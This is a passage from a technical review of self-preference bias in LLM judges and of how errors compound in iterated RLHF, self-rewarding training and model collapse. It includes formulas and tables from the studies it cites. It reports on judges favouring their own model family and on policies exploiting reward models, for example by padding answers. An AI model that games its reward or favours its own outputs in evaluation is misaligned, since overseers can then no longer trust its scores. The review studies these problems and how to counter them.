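A judge may also favour models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model, one can be a fine-tuned version of the other or trained on its output, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from *UltraFeedback*. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to judge $i$'s student, the preference leakage score for two judges is

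$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student's answer over that of Gemini's student 60% of the time, and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, each term is 20%, and the score is also 20%. For evenly matched students, the score is the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points.

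For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was only −0.1% and 1.7%. Every large score involves Gemini, and a strong preference in Gemini alone would produce much the same pattern, because the score can't show whether one or both judges favour their own students.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

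| How the generator is related to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and another was trained on the first model's answers. The judge favoured the second model almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's answers. A generator's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is independent of the labeller.

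The judges did about as well as guessing at recognising their own students' answers. But a small trained classifier could identify which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. In a test with a newer Gemini as judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. A judge can apparently respond to a familiar style without identifying whose it is.

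### Is it self-preference or guesswork?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference comes from poor judgement on hard questions. Suppose a judge gets a maths problem wrong, then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it can't solve the problem, it may guess, and will then pick its own wrong answer about half the time. A study that counts these choices as self-preference will record a large bias.

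To correct for this, the researchers also had the judge compare another model's wrong answer with the same correct one. The measure of self-preference is the difference

$$P(\text{picks its own wrong answer})-P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

A judge that guesses both times scores zero. The researchers applied this correction to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons, and it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

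The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. The table shows how often judges from the Qwen2.5 series picked their own answers when those were worse, on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The excess, in percentage points, is what remains after the correction.

| Judge's size | AlpacaEval: picks own worse answer | Excess | MMLU: picks own wrong answer | Excess |
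|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72B | Not listed | Not listed | 62.0% | 19.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but guesswork explained a smaller share of those mistakes, and under half at 32B. Developers usually choose strong models as labellers, so the average probably understates the problem for those labellers. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to pick the worse summary when it was its own than when it was another model's.

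The test is also less informative about families than about individual models. It matches answers only by whether they lost to the same reference answer, so it may compare a Qwen judge's own answer with one from another Qwen model, and any preference for the whole family would then cancel out. Another weakness is that, on open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answers were worse.

### Selections without any writing

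Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence, and nobody wrote the stories. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

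When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

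That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With them included, the effect was 0.181. A further analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. It found no significant average effect, but the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being scored. A developer who uses a single labeller needs to know that labeller's bias, which an average near zero doesn't reveal.

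Chae and colleagues then told the judges where each selection supposedly came from. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when told it was their own than when told it came from another language model, whether or not this was true. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. The effect was smaller for research proposals rewritten in a uniform style.

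The true source made no difference in these labelled tests, but that result was almost guaranteed. The researchers had paired selections or proposals that the judge scored almost equally when it didn't know the source, which removed most of any existing self-preference in advance.

Real model names can have different effects, because judges also respond to a rival's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false. Developers can avoid this by hiding the names. If a pipeline labels both answers in a pair as the labeller's own, the effect should roughly cancel out.

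### The same answer, different judges

In the medical study, the preference persisted even when names were hidden. Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions from practising US doctors and two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven judges. This controls for quality because all the judges ranked the same answer.

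On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing the names reduced the average from 1.24 to 1.15. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large as on the written questions.

The two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes each model's preference for its own answers. Combining it with the first figure gives a rough way to separate the two. Let $a$ be the number of places by which a model favours its own answer, and $b$ the number by which the other model in its family favours that answer, both relative to the six judges from other families. Then

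$$a-\frac{b}{7}=1.22,\qquad \frac{a+b}{2}=1.27$$

which gives about 1.4 for $a$ and 1.2 for $b$. So the preference seems to be mostly for the family's answers, and using a sibling of the generator as the labeller would offer little protection.

These figures show that the judges' rankings differ by model family, but not which rankings are right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, and a judge might rank its own answer higher because that answer is right on a point that the other judges get wrong.

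*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference separately, with no judge assessing its own answers. Judges from four families compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. An answer's support is the share of comparisons it wins, counting half a win when reversing the order changes the verdict.

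| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) Comparing different judges of the same answers shows that Qwen and Yi have the same bias. A common alternative compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which gives Qwen a bias of 16 points (62.0% against 46.0%) and Yi almost none (49.7% against 50.1%). This measure doesn't account for answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

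Two people also judged a sample of the pairs but agreed on only two thirds of them. Adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on did not shrink the family effect. Judges assigned each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned one from another family, and adjusting for this difference in predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding about style, but it doesn't prove that judges favour text because it is predictable.

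The average difference of 6.7 points may understate the difference for judges with consistent verdicts. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and those pairs count as ties. Among the consistent verdicts, the difference was 21.1 points, but these verdicts are a selected group and come disproportionately from some judges.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies hold different things fixed, so they can correctly reach opposite results about the same judge. Suppose a judge uses numbered steps in its own answers and rewards them in other models' answers. Roytburg and colleagues' test would find no self-preference if another model's wrong answer also used numbered steps, because the judge would favour both. Ansari and colleagues' test would find a preference, because the judge ranks its own answer higher than judges with other preferences do.

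The second result matters more to a developer training a reward model. The labels favour numbered steps, and the reward model learns the same weight for them whether the judge favours the format itself or its resemblance to the judge's own writing.

The tasks also differ, because Chae and colleagues' judges saw only story ingredients, while labellers read full answers. Li and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that the preference depends mostly on style. If so, it should largely disappear when judges see only ingredients, which makes Chae and colleagues' result weak evidence about labellers that read full answers.

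Judges also vary in whether they favour their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), by contrast, all the tested models that handle images favoured their own output, and Qwen-based models mostly favoured one another's.

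### From judges to reward models

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of labels alone. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on human-written data, then trained it by direct preference optimisation on pairs that either GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students learned from the teachers' own answers. So labels seem to pass on some of the labeller's preferences, but much less than written answers do.

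Even this result is hard to interpret. Preference training is supposed to produce answers the labeller likes more, so we would expect some positive score even from an unbiased labeller with slightly different standards. The experiment also had no separate reward model, and it didn't test whether the trained policies favoured one family's style.

Malik and colleagues did test reward models on eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found the slight preference for the starting model's answers described earlier. But GPT-4o labelled all their Tulu pairs, so they couldn't compare labellers. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve labelling the same pairs with models from two families, training otherwise identical reward models on each set of labels, and comparing the scores those reward models give to both families' answers.

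Awuni and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what such a test might find. Averaged over the four families, a judge gave its own family 55.1% support, where an unbiased judge would give 50%. A reward model that could recognise the family's style and learned only from these labels would give it a weight of

$$\log\frac{0.551}{0.449}\approx 0.20$$

That is small compared with the 1.39 in the stock-phrase example, but a policy could still raise its score by imitating the labeller's family. If the reward model is also trained from a model in that family, the preference it inherits may add to the one in the labels.

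This estimate applies only to pairs of answers from different families. When one model writes both answers, a preference for one family can't affect the choice. The labeller can still prefer whichever answer it finds more predictable, and reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards that model's most typical writing. None of these studies measured that effect, and comparisons between families can't detect it.

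Developers can reduce the bias between families by choosing a labeller unrelated to any of the generators, or by using a balanced panel. When one judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Instructing a judge to avoid the bias seems to do little. In Li and colleagues' tests on pairs that people had also judged, GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students by 17.8 points without a corrective prompt and 18.3 with one. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced this to 7.3. But a developer first has to know which models are related, and most companies don't disclose whose output they trained on.

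## Do errors grow over successive rounds?

A reward model that scores answers from its labeller's model family 0.20 too high does little harm in one round of training. Over many rounds, the effect depends mostly on where the later scores come from. If the reward model never changes, its error stays the same size, but the policy shifts further towards the overrated answers each round. If the policy scores its own answers, the error can grow. Fresh labels from outside the cycle can shrink it, at least in simulations.

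### How a small preference takes over

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request. Users pick the one they like, and the picked pictures enter datasets that can train later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this cycle repeats. Their results apply equally to a reward model that picks among a policy's answers.

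In each round, the model writes $K$ answers to a prompt. A person or a reward model picks one, following the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options:

$$P(\text{pick }x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

The next model trains only on the picked answers. Suppose that $K$ is large and that answers of type $y$ make up a share $p_t(y)$ of the model's output in round $t$. About $K\,p_t(y)$ of the candidates are then of that type. The sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$ over the model's answers, so each of these candidates wins with a probability of about $e^{r(y)}$ divided by that amount. Multiplying the number of candidates by this probability gives the type's share in the next round:

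$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_z p_t(z)\,e^{r(z)}}$$

Each round multiplies a type's share by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects all types equally, so it cancels out when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}=\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\,e^{t(r_A-r_B)}$$

Take two equally common types of answer whose rewards differ by 0.1. In a single comparison the favoured type wins only 52.5% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Repeated selection turns this into near-total dominance:

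| Rounds | Ratio of A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The policy shifts toward A by the same amount whatever the reason for A's higher score. That is an improvement if A is really better, but if the 0.1 is the reward model's mistake, the policy has almost stopped producing answers that were just as good. A mistake can also outweigh a real difference. If B is better by 0.05 but the reward model overrates A by 0.15, A again scores 0.1 higher and the table doesn't change.

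Choosing among fewer answers slows this down. With only two per choice, the ratio after 50 rounds is about 12.6 to 1. In general, no answer's share can grow more than $K$-fold in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up giving only the highest-scoring answers that it could give at the start. An answer that the first model could not give never appears, however highly the reward model would have scored it. Answers that tie for the top score keep their relative shares, so two equally good metaphors both remain only if the reward model gives them exactly the same score.

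With many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds of selection also give the same result as a single run of RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for diverging from the starting model. Fifty rounds are equivalent to one run with a penalty of 0.02. So if the reward model stays fixed, repeating the cycle has the same effect as optimising harder in one run.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a language model picked up the preferences of a fixed reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by direct preference optimisation on the *UltraFeedback* prompts, with a small reward model called PairRM ranking the answers. When they replaced other models' answers with Mistral's own, the trained model's answers grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters on average. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.8 points, but only by 2.9 after a correction for length. Training over several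 rounds improved the scores further and made the excess length worse. Machine-written prompts gave slightly shorter answers and higher win rates than the original prompts, so they didn't cause the excess length.

### What real data change

Suppose that in each round only a share $s$ of the training data consists of picked answers. The rest is real data in which A and B are equally common. With many candidates per choice, A's share settles at the value $p$ that solves

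$$p=\frac{1-s}{2}+s\,\frac{p\,e^{0.1}}{p\,e^{0.1}+1-p}$$

| Real data in each round | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

Even 1% of real data keeps B from disappearing, but real data hold the policy back from A just as much when A is the better answer.

Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained on such a mixture scores higher than it did at the start and stays within a fixed distance of the real data. Their proof of the distance limit requires picked answers to make up less than $1/K$ of the data, which is a quarter for Midjourney's four pictures. The two-type example stays stable with a far larger share of picked answers, so this condition may be stricter than necessary.

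In an experiment with small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, a generator made 50,000 images per round, of which 2,500 were kept. The reward was a classifier's confidence that it had recognised the object. This reward doesn't refer to any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. When two thirds of the data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

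Social bias can grow in the same way. Suppose half of a model's biographies of surgeons are about women, and the reward model scores the ones about men 0.1 higher. By the formula, 73% would be about men after ten rounds of selection. To attribute such a shift to synthetic data, researchers need to know what repeated training does without it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies social bias in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies, so it includes a comparison model trained repeatedly on only human-written ones.

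### Other models, shifting tastes and divided opinions

Work from 2026 drops the assumption that a single model answers to a single, unchanging taste.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's output as well as on real data and answers picked by people. The researchers prove that the pair settles into one stable state if both models keep getting enough real data. Their proof assumes training objectives simpler than those of neural networks, but their experiments gave similar results without that assumption.

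In this stable state, adding more human-picked data for one model can make the other model worse, and sometimes the first one too. Suppose one company's users like short answers and another's like detailed ones. If the second company trains on the first company's output, careful selection by the first company's users makes the second model too brief for the second company's users. The first model then trains on the second model's output, so the effect can reach the first model too.

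Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people's tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on output that people pick, any answer with a large enough head start eventually takes over and people come to prefer it, so the outcome depends on which answer starts ahead. If it also trains on enough data from a fixed reference set, the system reaches the same outcome from every starting point.

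Wei and colleagues cite evidence that people who write with a biased AI assistant shift their opinions towards the assistant's. Labellers who read chatbot answers all day may likewise learn to like the chatbot's habits. Their labels would then be less independent of the models than they seem, which would weaken the case for treating human labels as outside information.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It assumes two groups of people with different tastes, where each choice follows the first group's taste with probability $q$ and the second's otherwise. If each group scores the other's favourite answers much lower than its own, and neither taste sustains the remaining answers, the model keeps both groups' favourites even without real data. The first group's favourites end up with a share close to $q$.

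How close depends on the gap in scores. Suppose the first group's taste applies 70% of the time. If each group scores the other's favourites 3 points below its own, the proof shows that the first group's long-run share is between 68% and 74%. If the gap is only 1 point, the range widens to between 53% and 100%, so the proof no longer rules out that the second group's favourites disappear.

Standard reward modelling doesn't give this protection because it merges both groups into one score. If 70% of labels favour A over B, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Selecting with that score for ten rounds makes A nearly 4,800 times as common as B, although three people in ten prefer B. A developer would have to train separate reward models and switch between them to benefit from Falahati and colleagues' result.

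### When the model scores its own answers

In these theories, the preferences come from people, or at least from a source that the policy's training doesn't directly change. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy score its own answers. They reasoned that a fixed reward model can't improve along with the policy and may eventually limit its progress.

They began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They also gave it 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model had written these gradings itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each later round then ran as follows:

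1. A separate chat model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair.
5. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs produced the next model.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after training on only the human-based examples, 15.4% after one round of training on self-made pairs, and 20.4% after two. Its rankings of answers also came closer to people's. It did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

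Two rounds are too few to show whether errors build up. The researchers themselves expected the gains to level off in practice.

### Answers that grow alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 19.7%, but its score on the harder Arena-Hard test peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth.

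The two answers in each pair had meanwhile become more alike. In scores from a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. The policy had improved enough that even its worst answer to a prompt was now fairly good.

Similar answers leave little to learn from. Let $h_{\text{chosen}}$ and $h_{\text{rejected}}$ be the model's internal representations of the two answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the part of the training step that gives it its direction can be no larger than

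$$C\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert$$

where $C$ is a constant for that pair. As the representations move together, the training signal fades to nothing. An ordinary reward model has the same limitation, because its own training step contains the same difference between representations.

To restore the contrast, the researchers drew rejected answers from both the original model and the current one and kept the lowest-scoring. They then trained a temporary version of the model on these pairs and replaced the chosen answers with its answers wherever those scored higher. After two rounds, which needed about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the win rate was 29.4%. With only the original model's answers added, and no temporary version, it was 29.1% after four rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping old, worse answers in the data.

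This repairs the signal without making the labels more accurate. The current model still does all the scoring, so a stronger signal also reinforces that model's mistakes. The repair also makes the chosen answers come mostly from newer versions of the model and the rejected ones from older versions. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the version instead of the quality.

Both ordinary self-rewarding and the researchers' fix worked markedly better when a better judge, an outside model with 13 billion parameters, did the scoring. An outside judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as the model judging itself.

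Shen and colleagues also found that a model's own chosen and rejected answers are much more alike than answers from outside models, but they suspect that this makes the training steps too large, because the policy is forced to tell apart answers that the reward model can't rank reliably. They think this causes some of the excess length. Wang and colleagues' proof only sets an upper limit on the size of the steps, so noisy labels could still do harm before the signal disappears.

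### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the error of repeated self-rewarding shrinks as the number of samples per round grows, and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. They describe these as the first rigorous guarantees for the method. Whether the results show that a model can correct itself depends on what counts as the reward.

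Fu and colleagues assume that the model scores an answer by how likely it is to write it:

$$r_t(y)=\log p_t(y)$$

Their "error" is then the chance that, on a random prompt, the model is not yet nearly certain of its own top answer. The theorem guarantees confidence in that answer but not that the answer is right.

The repeated-selection formula makes the consequences easy to see. If $b$ is how strongly training follows the reward, then with unlimited data each round gives

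$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)\,e^{b\log p_t(y)}=p_t(y)^{1+b}$$

so the ratio between two answers rises to the power $1+b$ in every round. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and $b$ is 0.25. In the first round this has almost the same effect as a fixed reward that favours A by 0.1. After that, the two cases separate:

| Rounds | Share of A with a fixed reward | Share of A when the model's own probability is the reward |
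|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |
| 20 | 92% | Over 99.99% |

A fixed reward favours answer A equally strongly in every round. When the model instead rewards the answers it already gives the highest probability, each round makes A more probable and raises its reward, so the next round favours A more strongly. If A is wrong, the error in the reward grows along with the error in the answers.

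The effect of the starting model's low confidence fades over the rounds. Fu et al. measure low confidence as 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer, averaged over prompts. In the example, the answer that is ahead at the start stays ahead, so the initial mistakes remain. He et al. found much the same when they rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

This kind of reward can still be useful when the answer the model rates most probable is usually right, and Fu and colleagues point to reasoning tasks on which it has outperformed trained reward models. Yuan and colleagues' model graded answers against written criteria, so its grades could differ from its own probabilities, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to that method.

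### The same mistakes with a frozen judge

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of error growth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about safety, with the model judging whether its own answers were acceptable. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts. At the start, GPT-5 accepted 89.9% of the model's answers and agreed with 84.8% of its verdicts. After three undisturbed rounds of self-rewarding, these figures rose to 92.2% and 91.1%.

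The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts at random to see how bad the labels could get before the loop failed. The third and fifth agreement figures below follow from the share they reversed.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in acceptable answers after three rounds, in points |
|---|---|
| 84.8% | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 33.9% | −34.3 |
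| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Improvement turned into decline within a few percentage points. A smaller Llama model showed a similar switch at a different level, so 80% isn't a general threshold.

Bad labels would harm any policy, so a decline alone doesn't prove that errors grow. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a judge that was frozen after the first training update, while the original judge kept changing with the policy. When agreement started at 72.1%, the share of acceptable answers fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round with the changing judge, but by only 0.1 with the frozen one. When agreement started at 17.0%, the share fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

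A score of 72.1% means the first update caused a drop of only about half a point, and nearly all the damage came later, from the loop. Freezing the judge prevented that later damage, even though it added no new outside information. This fits Wu and colleagues' condition for collapse.

The result may overstate the danger for ordinary reward models. In self-rewarding, the same model writes answers and judges them, so training it on a bad label directly changes the judge. A separate reward model changes only when someone retrains it. But the result could also understate the danger, because Zhu and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, while real labellers' mistakes often follow a pattern.

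### Fresh labels in every round

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests the opposite arrangement, in which the reward model changes every round but the source of its labels never does. The policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers. In each of four rounds:

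1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The fixed model, serving as the gold standard, labelled the pairs.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting weights.
4. They trained a policy to raise the new reward model's score, and checked its answers against the gold standard.

In the first round, the policy exploited the reward model so badly that its gold-standard score fell below zero once it had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the best-performing methods kept the score positive at that same distance, and the new reward model's scores matched the gold standard much better. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method.

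How the researchers combined the rounds mattered a great deal. Training each reward model on all the pairs collected so far worked best, though these models also had up to four times as much data, which probably explains part of their advantage. But the improvement didn't come just from having more pairs, because reward models trained only on the latest pairs, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also did much better than the first-round model.

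When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the ones from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, combining their scores came close to the results from pooling all the data.

The cycle improved because the gold standard's labels could differ from the reward model's. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers, so the policy starts padding. In the next round, the gold standard scores padded answers below less padded ones, and the new reward model trains on comparisons that were missing before. If the first reward model had labelled those pairs, it would have preferred the padded answers, and the new model would have learned the same mistake. The policy writes the answers in both cases, so the experiment supports combining model-written answers with outside labels.

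Few developers have labels that are right by definition, as these are. People disagree with one another, and their tastes may drift towards the model's output, as Wei and colleagues assume.

Even perfect labels didn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. The most reliable method restarted the policy from its original weights in every round. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average gold-standard score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new labels. Starting each round from weights partway between the original and latest ones worked better, but it didn't fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong. A developer who discovers a reward model's mistake late may therefore need to go back to an earlier policy as well as collect new labels.

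## How much human data is enough, and where should it go?

Nobody has a general figure for how much human data is enough. One theoretical paper finds that a single synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving with more data. Another finds that a single real example per round can prevent collapse. The two papers define collapse differently, so both can be right. Practical evidence is more informative about where human effort should go. In the best-documented case, carefully researched human labels helped far more than quick ones, and much of their value came from guiding model labellers.

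### Two meanings of collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) study one round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Their main model is a linear regression with $d$ inputs, and the synthetic outputs come from slightly wrong weights. Suppose there are $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a share $p$ of them is synthetic, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic outputs are from the truth. With many examples per input, the error on real data is roughly

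$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at $p^2c^2$ unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. The paper calls this "strong model collapse".

The level can be very low, though. With $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Synthetic share | Error left with unlimited data | Examples per input before the two terms are equal |
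|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

So one synthetic example in 1,000 eventually stops the gains, but in this case a developer would need about a million examples per input to notice. In preference data, models commonly write and label most of the pairs. With that large a synthetic share, the gains stop almost immediately if the synthetic labels are poor.

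Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories, mixing in stories written by another GPT-2. Even moderate amounts of these stories slowed the improvement from adding more data. They expect the improvement to level off eventually, but their experiments didn't reach that point. The "real" stories were also written by a language model, Mixtral. In this theory, "real" data are data like those in the test, whether a person or a model wrote them. For a reward model, real data would be the judgements of the people it is meant to represent.

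*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of synthetic data doesn't necessarily do harm at large scale. Mixing rephrased text with natural text sped up training considerably, but textbook-style text written from scratch by a model often made results worse. This fits the formula, in which both the quality and the share of synthetic data matter.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) has a reassuring result for exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models. In each round, the current model generates a large number of examples, and the next model is trained on those plus a few from outside. With standard fitting and no outside examples, the models lose variety until they can produce only a few kinds of output. In the cases the researchers worked through, one outside example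 in every round was enough to prevent this, however many examples the model generated.

Preventing collapse in this sense is a low bar. Take a model that has to learn one number, the share of people who prefer answer A, and suppose the true share $q$ is 50%. If $m$ outside examples arrive per round, the paper's formula for the long run implies that the estimate keeps wandering around the truth with a standard deviation of

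$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{2m+1}}$$

| Outside examples per round | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points |

With one outside example per round, the model's estimate is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. The model hasn't collapsed, because the estimate doesn't get stuck at either end, but the estimate is useless. One outside example per round is also too few for rare content. If one prompt in 1,000 is about crushing tablets, a single outside prompt per round will cover that subject about once in 1,000 rounds.

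King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The paper itself qualifies this, saying that the effect depends on the model and the outside data. The university also reports a similar result for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says that tests on larger models are still to come. In the paper's simulations, the number of rounds before collapse grew in proportion to the number of examples per round, so a developer who generates 50,000 prompts a round and stops after four or five rounds is far from the point of collapse.

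Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keep reducing the error, and Jangjoo and colleagues ask whether any variety survives endless retraining. A pipeline with one outside example per round would keep some variety, but more data would not keep reducing its error. Neither paper gives developers a target percentage of human data, and neither studies reward models.

How the developer uses the good data also matters. *Escaping Collapse* describes a training procedure, inspired by boosting, that converges to an optimal language model even if almost all of the non-synthetic data is poor. It concludes that the amount of curation needed for steady improvement is nearly minimal.

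### What more labels can't fix

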